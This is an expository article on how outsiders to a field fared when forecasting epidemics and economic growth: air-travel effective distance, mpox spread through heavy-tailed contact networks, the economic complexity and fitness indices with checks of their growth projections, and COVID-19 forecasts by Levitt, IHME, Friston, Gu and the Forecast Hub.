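Brockmann and Dirk Helbing showed in 2013 why flights predict arrival dates so well. They defined the effective distance from one airport to another as

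$$d = 1 - \ln P$$

where P is the share of passengers leaving the first airport who fly to the second. If P is 10%, the distance is 3.3, and if it is 0.1%, the distance is 7.9. For SARS in 2003 and the flu of 2009, arrival times rose roughly in a straight line with effective distance, and followed it much more closely than distance in kilometers. The logarithm appears because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. A city that receives a tenth as many travelers has to wait until the outbreak is ten times as large, which takes about 13 days if cases double every four days. For the same reason, canceling 90% of flights delays an epidemic by about 13 days and does not stop it.

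These models succeeded with a measured network. Airlines record how many people fly between cities, so the modelers could use the actual numbers, and their forecasts did not depend on whether the traffic followed a power law.

### Mpox in 2022

Very unequal numbers of sexual partners have explained more about mpox than about any other disease. Before 2022, people mainly caught mpox from animals in central and western Africa, and outbreaks elsewhere had died out. The 2022 outbreak caused more than 87,000 cases within a year, about 30,000 of them in the United States, according to *Modeling the 2022 mpox outbreak with a mechanistic network model*. Most were among gay and bisexual men.

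Akira Endo and colleagues, most of them epidemiologists in London, offered an explanation in June 2022, when the outbreak was only weeks old. They fitted a model to British surveys of sexual behavior and found that a small number of men with very many partners could raise R0 well above 1 among men who have sex with men, even if the virus was no more contagious than in earlier outbreaks, which had died out.

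A made-up population shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 940 of 1,000 men have one partner during the time they would be infectious, 50 have five and ten have 30, and the chance of transmission is one in five per partner. The mean square number of partners divided by the mean is 7.5, so R0 is 1.5. Using only the mean, which is about 1.5 partners, would give an R0 of 0.3. If five of the ten most active men become immune, the average number of new infections per case drops to 0.9 and the outbreak starts to shrink, even though almost all the other men can still catch the disease.

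*Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* (Murayama, Pearson and colleagues, including Endo, 2023) used this mechanism to explain how large the outbreaks became. *Dynamic Landscape of Mpox Importation Risks Driven by Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks* (Jung, Miura and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the risk of mpox reaching new countries. Vaccination and men's decisions to have fewer partners also reduced transmission in 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to immunity among the most active men.

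Genetic data from New York fit the same account. *Transmission dynamics of the 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City* compares the transmission clusters of mpox with those of HIV and finds that a heavy-tailed network can explain the epidemic. Earlier introductions of the virus caused larger clusters on average, and the largest clusters had probably begun before doctors identified the first dozen cases. The study does not determine whether the network is scale-free.

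## 2009 to 2026: economic complexity and forecasts of national growth

Customs offices record what each country exports, so modelers of world trade can work with a measured network, as the modelers of air travel did. César Hidalgo, who trained as a physicist and had worked on networks with Barabási, joined the economist Ricardo Hausmann, a former planning minister of Venezuela, at Harvard to study these records. In *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) ranked countries by what they exported and argued that the ranking helps predict growth.

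Hausmann had already tried something similar with two other economists, Jason Hwang and Dani Rodrik. They rated a product as sophisticated if rich countries exported it, which meant using income to explain income. The new method uses no income data. It assumes that a country can make a product only if it has all the necessary capabilities, such as skills, laws and infrastructure. Hidalgo and Hausmann compare capabilities to Lego pieces in a child's bucket. Nobody can see into the bucket, but the models the child builds give some idea of what is in it.

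### Building the index

Large countries export more of almost everything, so the method first corrects for size. Let $x_{cp}$ be the value of country c's exports of product p. The country's revealed comparative advantage is the product's share of its exports divided by the product's share of world trade:

$$\mathrm{RCA}_{cp} = \frac{x_{cp}\,/\sum_{p} x_{cp}}{\sum_{c} x_{cp}\,/\sum_{c,p} x_{cp}}$$

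In 2010 soybeans made up 7.8% of Brazil's exports and 0.35% of world trade, so Brazil's figure was about 22. The next step is a table M with a row for each country and a column for each product. An entry is 1 if the revealed comparative advantage is above 1, and 0 otherwise. Here is a made-up table for four countries:

| Country | X-ray machines | Medicines | Shirts | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
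| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up a row gives the country's diversity, $k_{c,0}$. Adding up a column gives the product's ubiquity, $k_{p,0}$, the number of countries that export it. B and C both have a diversity of 2, and medicines and cocoa both have a ubiquity of 2. To separate them, Hidalgo and Hausmann average back and forth between countries and products:

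$$k_{c,N} = \frac{\sum_p M_{cp}\,k_{p,N-1}}{\sum_p M_{cp}}, \qquad k_{p,N} = \frac{\sum_c M_{cp}\,k_{c,N-1}}{\sum_c M_{cp}}$$

The exporters of medicines, A and B, have an average diversity of 2.5, and the exporters of cocoa, C and D, have an average of 1.5. Cocoa therefore seems to be rare for some reason other than being difficult to produce. Raw diamonds are a real example, since few countries export them and some of those export little else. The average for shirt exporters is 2.33. Averaging these values over each country's products gives 2.42 for B and 1.92 for C, which breaks the tie after one round trip.

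| Country | Diversity | After one round trip | After two | Final index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.61 | 2.48 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 2.42 | 2.41 | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 1.92 | 2.01 | −0.4 |
| D | 1 | 1.50 | 1.71 | −1.4 |

The numbers also move closer together with each round trip, and if the averaging went on forever, all four would end up at 2.25. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015) counts this among the method's mathematical flaws. The remedy is to look for the pattern of differences that fades most slowly. One round trip multiplies the list of country values by the matrix

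$$\tilde M_{cc'} = \sum_p \frac{M_{cp}\,M_{c'p}}{k_{c,0}\,k_{p,0}}$$

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of values y that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, so that $\tilde M y = \lambda y$. The largest eigenvalue λ is 1, and its eigenvector gives every country the same value, so it cannot rank them. The economic complexity index is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the example that eigenvalue is about 0.72, so each further round trip shrinks the remaining differences by about 28%.

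Hidalgo and Hausmann's export data contain similar pairs of countries. Malaysia and Pakistan each exported 104 products, but on average 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's.

### The growth claim

Complex economies are mostly rich. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity*, first published by Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues (2011), claims that countries with more complex economies than their income would suggest should grow faster than others, while those with higher incomes than their complexity would suggest should grow more slowly. Its main examples were India for faster growth and Greece for slower growth.

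Hidalgo and Hausmann tested this in 2009 by regressing growth in income per person from 1985 to 2005 on initial income and their measures of complexity. Their predictions improved with more rounds of averaging, and the results were similar for ten-year and five-year periods. For the 2013 edition of the *Atlas*, Hausmann and colleagues used 301 observations of more than 100 countries from 1978 to 2008. Initial income, growth in natural-resource exports and a separate constant for each decade explained 29% of the variance in growth. Adding the complexity index raised this to 47%, and adding a measure of how close a country is to new complex products raised it to 50%. At a given income, a country one standard deviation higher on the index grew 1.9 percentage points a year faster, which would make it about 21% richer than the other country after ten years.

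These are good results for growth economics, where most variables explain little. But they overstate how well anyone could have forecast growth, because the regression includes the decade's rise in resource exports and its worldwide growth rate, which a forecaster would not know in advance. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) reports a simpler regression for 1999–2009 and 2009–2019, with 172 observations and no resource exports. Initial income alone explains 9% of the variance, adding the index raises this to 19%, and letting the index's effect depend on income raises it to 23%. The index still helps in this regression, though less impressively, and half of the data comes from after the period that the *Atlas* used. The two regressions measure income differently, so they are not strictly comparable.

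The 2011 publicity called the *Atlas* ten times more accurate at predicting growth than the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index. Ratios like this compare how much each measure adds to the other in explaining past growth, not the size of their forecast errors. In the 2013 edition, the complexity measures explained 15% of the variance in past growth that the competitiveness ranking missed, while the ranking explained 1% that the complexity measures missed.

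### What happened to the projections

The 2011 edition of *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* projected growth in income per person from 2009 to 2020 for 128 countries. These are the oldest *Atlas* projections whose forecast period has ended, and nobody seems to have published a systematic assessment of their accuracy. The table below covers the ten most populous countries, a rule used to avoid picking convenient cases. The actual growth figures are approximate, come from World Bank national accounts, and stop in 2019 to exclude the pandemic.

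| Country | Projected growth (% a year) | Growth in 1999–2009 | Actual growth in 2009–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.3 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| India | 4.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| United States | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Indonesia | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Pakistan | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Nigeria | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Bangladesh | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Russia | 2.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Japan | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

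The projections missed by about 1.4 percentage points on average. A forecast of 2.9% growth for all ten countries, the average of the projections, would have missed by 1.9 points, so the projections contained some information about how growth would differ between countries. But assuming that each country would repeat its previous decade would also have missed by 1.4 points. If 2020 is included, the projections do slightly better, missing by about 1.4 points against 1.6 for the previous-decade assumption. Ten countries are too few to settle which method is better, but anyone with the full list could run the same comparison for all 128.

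The projections did well on Russia and Nigeria, whose earlier growth had depended on rising oil prices. A forecaster who extrapolated that growth would have been badly wrong. The projections did worst on Bangladesh, which ranked 103rd in complexity and grew quickly while still exporting mostly clothes. The *Atlas* also projected 2.5% for Ethiopia, whose official figures show more than 6%. Poor countries can apparently grow fast for a decade by doing more of something simple. For South Africa, the projection of 2.9% a year per person was too high. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, put growth in total output at 2.5% a year in 2010–14 and 1.0% in 2015–19, barely faster than the population.

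A second set of projections, *New 2025 Global Growth Projections Predict China's Further Slowdown* (2017), released by Hausmann's center at Harvard, put total growth to 2025 at 7.7% a year for India and 4.4% for China. India averaged about 6% and China about 5.5%, so India grew faster by about half a percentage point instead of the projected 3.3.

### Fitness and the comparison with the IMF

A group of physicists in Rome around Luciano Pietronero thought that averaging was the wrong way to combine a country's products. Because Hidalgo and Hausmann's index is an average, a country that adds a simple product to its exports can lower its own score, even though it has lost no capabilities. In 2012 Andrea Tacchella, Pietronero and colleagues proposed a measure called fitness, which adds up products instead:

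$$\tilde F_c^{(n)} = \sum_p M_{cp}\,Q_p^{(n-1)}, \qquad \tilde Q_p^{(n)} = \frac{1}{\sum_c M_{cp}\,/\,F_c^{(n-1)}}$$

F is a country's fitness and Q is a product's complexity. All values start at 1, and after each step the computer divides each set by its average. The second formula is nonlinear and gives most weight to a product's weakest exporter, on the reasoning that a product can't require much if a country with few capabilities can export it. In the made-up table, the first step gives the four countries a fitness of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Before rescaling, medicines then get a complexity of 1/(1/1.5 + 1/1) = 0.6, and cocoa gets 1/(1/1 + 1/0.5), or about 0.33.

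The group forecasts a country's growth by placing it on a chart of fitness against income per person, finding countries that were near the same point in the past, and seeing where they moved over the next five years. Weather forecasters once used the same approach, known as the method of analogues. In some parts of the chart, past countries moved in much the same direction. The physicists call these regions laminar, after smooth flow in a fluid. Elsewhere, the paths scatter and the method is of little use. A forecaster can therefore tell in advance which forecasts to trust.

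Tacchella and colleagues (2018), in *A dynamical systems approach to gross domestic product forecasting*, compared this method with the five-year forecasts of the International Monetary Fund, whose economists draw on far more data and knowledge about each country. They report that their method was more than 25% more accurate. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the comparison covered 169 countries and several five-year periods, and the two sets of errors were nearly independent. If so, averaging two equally accurate forecasts would cut the typical error by almost 30%.

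The size of the advantage is less certain. In *Economic Complexity* (2017), the same group called its forecasts "comparable, and slightly better", with improvements of 1 to 3% on one measure of error and 13 to 15% on another, and in *Economic Complexity* (2019) it again wrote "slightly better". The group developed its method when many of the outcomes were already known, whereas the IMF had to publish in advance. The IMF's five-year forecasts also tend to be too optimistic, so another model can improve on them just by predicting less growth. Even matching the IMF would be creditable for a model with two variables, but a fair comparison requires the physicists to publish their forecasts before the five years begin.

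Members of the group have themselves asked for stricter testing. In *Product Progression*, Albora, Pietronero and colleagues (2021) complained that the field had no systematic way to evaluate its methods, especially those for predicting a country's next products, and proposed testing them with out-of-sample forecasts.

### What the index measures

The most searching criticism came from Penny Mealy, Alexander Teytelboym and the physicist Doyne Farmer, who later helped forecast Britain's lockdown slump. In *Interpreting Economic Complexity*, Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2017) proved that the index is equivalent to spectral clustering, a standard technique for dividing a network into two groups with as little connection between them as possible. Let $S_{cc'}$ be the number of products that two countries both export, with rarer products counting for more. The index is the list of values y that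 minimizes

$$\frac{\sum_{c,c'} (y_c - y_{c'})^2\,S_{cc'}}{\sum_c k_{c,0}\,y_c^2} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_c k_{c,0}\,y_c = 0$$

In other words, it arranges countries along a line so that those with similar exports are close together. The calculation doesn't count capabilities or determine which end of the line is the complex one. Reversing every sign gives an equally good solution, so researchers choose the direction afterwards.

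The constraint on the right makes the index mathematically orthogonal to diversity, which many people had said it measured. The two are still correlated in export data. Mealy and colleagues also applied the index to jobs in British local authorities. Areas that scored higher tended to have higher earnings but to specialize in fewer industries. The City of London and Islington ranked near the top because they specialize in finance and professional services.

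This changes what the growth regressions mean without refuting them. They show that countries exporting the same kinds of things as Germany and Japan tend to grow faster than their incomes suggest, which is weaker support for telling a government to diversify. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) replies with a model in which output depends on unobserved capabilities and the index recovers how many each economy has. The two accounts are compatible. If countries with many capabilities export similar products, sorting countries by similarity will also sort them by capability. But the reply depends on how accurate its model of production is, and the older theorem needs no such model.

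Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Hausmann and colleagues argue that complexity "precedes and hence drives" income, but something else may cause both. Five of the eight countries with the highest projected growth in 2011 were Belarus, Moldova, Zimbabwe, Ukraine and Bosnia. All five had low incomes for their industries and skills, and a recent history of war, economic collapse or central planning. If bad government keeps a complex country poor, the gap between its complexity and income will last until the government improves. Income per person in Belarus grew by about 2% a year until 2019, half the projected rate.

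The *Atlas* leaves out services because they don't pass through customs, so India's software industry doesn't count toward the country's score. Hausmann and colleagues checked whether this mattered, using data on 12 categories of services. Adding services to goods hardly changed the index, and an index based on services alone did not predict growth. But the categories were broad, and one combined accountants with engineers and lawyers. Later researchers have looked for better data. *The Impact of Services on Economic Complexity* (2016) adds services to both the index and fitness, and *The Software Complexity of Nations* (2024) builds a similar index from the programming languages that people in each country use.

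The cutoff of 1 for revealed comparative advantage is a convention. Mealy and colleagues found that the index's correlation with income is strongest for cutoffs between 0.5 and 2, so the convention is reasonable. At a cutoff of zero, the index becomes the same as diversity. Bad data from one country can affect every other country's score, so the 2013 *Atlas* left out Iraq, Chad and Macau.

Hidalgo and Hausmann themselves pointed out the oldest gap in their method, which is that it doesn't explain how countries acquire capabilities. They did show that countries tend to move into products close to those they already export. The *Atlas* measures closeness by how often countries export both products. If 17 countries export wine, 24 export grapes and 11 export both, the closeness is 11/24, or 0.46. This helps predict a country's next product, but a minister can't use it to decide whether to build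 a port or a technical college. The 2013 edition says that its indexes define goals and "not the actions that lead to them."

*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) tries to fill the gap with a model of how activities grow. It predicts that more complex activities grow fastest in more complex economies, and checks this against exports from 2002 to 2022 and American payrolls. The paper describes this as a test of direction rather than an exact test. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) instead estimates the complexity of the capabilities themselves, then compares how well this estimate and the original index predict growth from 2006 to 2023.

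Governments and international bodies already use these methods, although these questions remain unsettled. The World Bank has included fitness among its indicators, according to *Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data* (2022). Major institutions have adopted few other ideas from econophysics. The Observatory of Economic Complexity, a separate website that grew out of Hidalgo's work, publishes its own growth forecasts to 2032. Hausmann's group at Harvard still updates the *Atlas* projections. The latest, based on trade data for 2024, rank Vietnam first and China second for growth over the coming decade, according to the Harvard Gazette.

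## 2020 to 2023: COVID-19 forecasts by modelers from outside epidemiology

Forecasters in the COVID-19 pandemic could learn within weeks whether they were right, while forecasters of national growth wait years. Health authorities published new counts every day, anyone could download them, and many people who had never modeled an epidemic did so. The best known included Michael Levitt, a Stanford biophysicist who had shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry; Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London; and Youyang Gu, a data scientist in his twenties who worked alone. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington had more influence than any of them. Its staff were experts on the statistics of disease and death, but not on modeling how infections spread.

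The table compares some of their forecasts with the numbers that officials later reported.

| Issued in 2020 | Forecaster | Method | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Levitt | Extrapolated fall in daily growth | China: 80,000 cases, 3,250 deaths | About 81,000 cases and 3,300 deaths a month later |
| Late March | IHME | Bell curve | US: 81,114 deaths by August | About 154,000 |
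| Early April | Friston | Dynamic causal model | London: daily deaths peak about 10 April | Peak about 8 April |
| Early April | IHME | Bell curve | US: about 60,000 deaths in the first wave | 107,000 by the end of May |
| Late April | Gu | Epidemic model tuned by computer | US: 80,000 deaths by 9 May | Just under 80,000 |
| 25 July | Levitt | Curve extrapolation | US: over in four weeks, under 170,000 deaths | About 178,000 by 25 August, 350,000 by the end of the year |

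### Levitt's curve in China and elsewhere

Levitt told The Stanford Daily that he did one useful thing "probably out of ignorance", which was to divide each day's deaths by the previous day's. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, total deaths were growing by 30% a day on 29 January and by 18% four days later. He first assumed that this percentage would keep falling in a straight line. Levitt, Scaiewicz and Zonta (2020), in *Predicting the Trajectory of Any COVID19 Epidemic From the Best Straight Line*, call that naive. By mid-March he had noticed that in many places the growth rate fell by about the same proportion every day. The total X then follows a Gompertz curve, which an actuary devised in 1825 to describe human mortality:

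$$X(t) = N\,\exp\!\left(-e^{-(t-T)/U}\right)$$

N is the final total, T is the day when new deaths peak, and U is the number of days in which the growth rate falls by about 63%. A plot of −ln(ln(N/X)) against time is a straight line only if N is right, so Levitt and colleagues had a computer try many values of N and keep the one that gave the straightest line.

The same curve shows why early forecasts of the final total are so unreliable. If g is the current daily growth rate, then

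$$N = X e^{gU}$$

Levitt and colleagues found values of U between one and three weeks. If 1,000 people have died and g is 20% a day, the final total is about 4,100 if U is 7 days and about 67,000 if U is 21 days. If g has already fallen to 2% a day when deaths reach 1,000, the totals are about 1,150 and 1,520.

When Levitt gave his figures for China, about 2,300 people had died there and the total was growing by about 5% a day. With a U of 7 days, the formula gives about 3,260 deaths. This was a good forecast, but he made it when China had already reported more than nine tenths of the outbreak's cases. (In April Wuhan added 1,290 deaths that it had missed to its count.) The Hill and BizPac Review's *Nobel laureate with proven track record expects US slowdown of COVID-19 sooner* (2020) then cited his success in China when reporting his optimism about the United States.

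The curve worked in China because the restrictions that slowed the virus stayed in place. The government sealed off Wuhan on 23 January and did not reopen it until April, when there were hardly any new cases. Levitt and colleagues suggested instead that many people had caught the virus unnoticed, so known cases soon ran out of people to infect. But even if China had 100 infections for every confirmed case, only about 0.6% of its population would have caught the virus. When the government dropped its restrictions in December 2022, most of the country caught it within about two months.

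An epidemic that shrinks because people have stopped meeting can grow again when they resume, whereas immunity, as in the SIR model, keeps it small for a while. A chart of deaths can look the same in both cases. In June 2020 Levitt and colleagues predicted that deaths in Germany, their example of a well-behaved outbreak, would level off at 9,019. The total was still about 9,300 at the beginning of September, but it reached about 33,000 by the end of the year. They predicted 97,987 deaths for Brazil and 13,573 for Russia, but the official totals at the end of the year were about 195,000 and 57,000.

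Levitt's July forecast for the United States failed sooner. About 146,000 people had died by then, and roughly 900 more were dying every day. At that rate, the total would reach about 174,000 by 25 August, which was closer to the actual number than his limit of 170,000. Four days before Levitt's tweet, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from many teams, had predicted 164,000 deaths by 15 August, with a 10% chance of more than 170,000 (UMass Amherst, *Weekly Update (Generated July 21, 2020) on the Cumulative U.S. Death Predictions*, 2020). The actual number was about 169,000, so the Hub's central forecast was also too low, but the outcome was within its range.

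Levitt had said the epidemic would be over when deaths from all causes were back to normal. When the four weeks were up, he told UnHerd that deaths were still about 5,000 a week above normal and that he should have given a range. A range would have improved his forecast of the number of deaths but not his claim that the epidemic was ending. In the same interview he said he expected no substantial winter wave. By January 2021 more than 3,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day.

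Gompertz curves did better over short periods. In the example with 1,000 deaths and 20% growth, the two values of U give about 2,400 and 3,300 deaths after one week, which are much closer together than the final totals. A team led from a physics department in Barcelona used Gompertz curves to make accurate two-week forecasts after correcting for how each country reported its cases (Villanueva, Conesa and colleagues, 2024, *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases allow accurate 2-week predictions of COVID-19*). Merski found that the curve fitted early case counts from 28 countries almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.998, but still made large errors because the final total was so uncertain.

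### Bell curves at IHME

IHME published its first forecasts on 26 March 2020, mainly to help hospitals prepare, and the White House was soon citing them. Aravkin (2020), who worked on the model, explains that it assumed a bell curve for daily deaths:

$$d(t) = \frac{N}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(t-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

N is again the final total, μ is the day of the peak and σ sets the width. IHME estimated all three for each place, partly using data from places where the epidemic was further along, and let the date of the peak depend on social distancing. It assumed that existing restrictions would stay in place and that the remaining ones would be imposed within three weeks.

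IHME argued that standard epidemic models assume random mixing and leave out the effects of shutdowns, and that deaths are more reliable data than cases (the Washington Free Beacon's *A Popular COVID-19 Model Just Got Rosier*). Its model predicted the peak well. According to Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020), it forecast that American deaths would peak at 2,271 on 15 April. The actual weekly average peaked at about 2,200 a day in the second half of April.

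The errors came after the peak. A bell curve is symmetrical, so one that rises from 200 deaths a day to a peak of 2,000 in three weeks falls back to 200 in the next three. Real epidemics often fall more slowly than they rise. If each case infects an average of 0.9 others about six days later, new infections take more than four months to fall by 90%. At the end of May 2020, about 1,000 Americans a day were still dying of COVID-19.

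As early as April 2020, the infectious disease specialists Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell wrote in *Caution Warranted* (2020) that the IHME model had no epidemiologic basis and that Hubei was the most complete example of a finished epidemic curve. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 deaths, so other countries could not expect the same decline. They also noted that IHME's forecast for New York had jumped from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* (2020) that such a model could serve as a baseline, but he would be surprised if people took it more seriously than that.

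Epidemiologists had made the same mistake before. In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir, the founder of the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service, fitted a bell curve to the AIDS epidemic. They predicted about 200,000 US cases in total and almost no new ones by the mid-1990s. By the end of 1995 the country had reported more than 500,000 cases.

*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder 2021) defends IHME by distinguishing forecasts from projections, as von Foerster had done in 1962. IHME's web page stated that it assumed full social distancing through May. Much of the country never adopted this, so the 60,000 deaths IHME projected in early April could have been right if the whole country had. That is a fair reading of the web page, but IHME's director called the numbers a forecast, and hospitals needed a forecast rather than a projection.

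The defense also can't explain errors in next-day forecasts, since changes in distancing could not have affected deaths that soon. Medical Xpress (2020) reported on a test of the first version of IHME's model in which the next day's deaths fell outside the 95% range in 70% of states. IHME's range for total American deaths over four months, 38,242 to 162,106 according to KQED, was wide enough to include the outcome.

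IHME first added together several bell curves with different peaks, which allowed for slower declines. In early May it switched to a model that included transmission, and its forecast for early August rose to about 134,000 deaths, much closer to the outcome.

### Friston and Gu

Friston's dynamic causal models came from brain imaging, where researchers use them to infer how regions of the brain influence one another. His COVID-19 version tracked where people were, whether they were infected, what symptoms they had and whether they had been tested, and estimated the rates of change from reported cases and deaths. It included transmission, unlike a Gompertz or bell curve. Its forecast for London was accurate but not very difficult to make. Britain had locked down on 23 March, and deaths from COVID-19 typically come about three weeks after infection, so a peak in deaths in the first half of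 April was likely.

Friston's broader claim, made in mid-2020, did worse. He argued that a large part of the population might not be susceptible to the virus, and compared these people to dark matter. Early death counts are poor evidence for this, because a smaller susceptible population and a more effective lockdown can produce nearly the same curve. Britain had about 42,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of September 2020 and over 80,000 more in the next six months. The more contagious Alpha variant caused some of these, but so many deaths are hard to explain if most people weren't susceptible.

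Gu had a computer search for the parameters that made a standard epidemic model best reproduce past reported deaths. His model could represent a slow decline, because it could estimate that each case was infecting slightly fewer than one other person. It also allowed for states reopening. Gu stopped forecasting deaths in October 2020. He later projected that the United States would reach herd immunity in the summer of 2021, but within months concluded that this was unlikely and renamed the projection.

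### The Forecast Hub and its scoring rule

Famous forecasters are a biased sample, so the best evidence comes from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which recorded every forecast in advance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020, and anyone could submit forecasts using any method. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

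Teams gave ranges as well as single numbers. Suppose that a range from l to u should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. If the outcome is y, the range gets the score

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. The first term penalizes a wide range and the others penalize missing the outcome. If a team gives a 50% range of 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, its score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. A range of 25 to 75 would have scored 50. But if 50 people had died, the narrow range would have scored 20 and the wide one 50. On average, a team therefore does best by reporting how uncertain it really is. The weighted interval score combines 11 such ranges with the error of the median forecast m:

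$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{11.5}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{11}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. It compared each model with a baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal last week's, and adjusted for how difficult each model's forecasts were to make. A relative score of 0.64 means 36% less error than the baseline. The table lists some of the 28 models, with the teams' main disciplines.

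| Team | Home discipline | Relative score | Outcomes inside its 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | All teams combined | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass Amherst | Computer science, biostatistics | 0.63 | 93% |
| Dean Karlen | Particle physics | 0.64 | 86% |
| Steve McConnell | Software engineering | 0.74 | 80% |
| Johns Hopkins, engineering | Systems engineering | 0.75 | 80% |
| Vespignani's group | Physics, then epidemiology | 0.77 | 71% |
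| IHME (later model) | Health statistics | 0.79 | 59% |
| Columbia | Public health | 0.92 | 72% |
| Johns Hopkins, public health | Epidemiology | 0.99 | 82% |
| Baseline | None | 1.00 | 88% |
| University of Michigan | Mainly physics | 1.18 | 63% |
| UCLA | Computer science | 1.37 | 31% |
| London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | Epidemiology | 3.17 | 87% |

Karlen and McConnell clearly beat several groups of professional epidemiologists, but the table doesn't support a general claim about disciplines. Physicists scored 0.64 and 1.18, and computer scientists worked on models that scored 0.63 and 1.37. Most disciplines have only one or two teams, and many teams included people from more than one discipline.

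The London School's very poor score of 3.17 probably comes mostly from a few enormous errors, since 87% of outcomes fell inside its 95% ranges. One of the group's models for Germany and Poland assumed that the current rate of infection would continue, which can produce such errors when an epidemic changes direction.

Cramer and colleagues also included only models that had submitted forecasts in at least 47 of the 79 weeks. This left out Gu, who had stopped forecasting, and nobody knows how many other outsiders stopped because their forecasts were bad.

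The task also made it easier for outsiders to do well. Deaths follow reported cases by a few weeks, so a forecaster can learn the relationship from data, and the Hub's teams found out every week how accurate their forecasts had been. Some of the best models represented transmission and others were mostly statistical, so forecasting up to four weeks ahead did not require modeling transmission. Using extra data, such as people's movements, did not guarantee accuracy.

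Every model was less accurate over longer horizons. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one. In the two models that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, errors at 20 weeks were about three to four times as large as at one week. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people's behavior would change during the forecast period.

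The ensemble was the most accurate forecaster overall, and the only one to beat the baseline in every state. From late July 2020, it took the median of all the models' forecasts. If five models predict 80, 90, 100, 120 and 900 deaths, the median is 100 and the mean is 258, so one extreme forecast has little effect on the median. The ensemble was rarely the best forecaster, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time. It predicted sudden changes poorly. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes.

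*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 models during 2021 and found that accurate central forecasts did not guarantee reliable ranges. For example, IHME's later model had a good relative score, but only 59% of outcomes fell inside its 95% ranges.

People sometimes forecast COVID-19 better than models did. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected forecasts from 32 volunteers, about half of whom called themselves experts in forecasting or epidemiology. For cases two weeks ahead, the volunteers' combined forecast had 11% less error than an ensemble of other teams' models, while the researchers' own epidemic model had 40% more error than the ensemble. The volunteers did less well on deaths, which models can predict partly from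 recent cases.

### Experts and the public

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports on an April 2020 survey in which 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public made four predictions about the end of the year. They also gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Estimated outcome | Experts' median | Public's median |
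|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 |

CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* reports that only 44% of outcomes fell inside the experts' own ranges, compared with 12% for the public. Members of the public who did well on a test of numeracy reached 16%, so being good with numbers was not enough to match the experts.

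But the survey did not compare epidemiologists with outside modelers. The experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modelers and 35 clinicians, but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist, with some people counted in more than one role. The researchers recruited them on social media, and most of them probably answered without running a model. In the survey, people in broadly relevant professions knew more than the public but were still much too confident.

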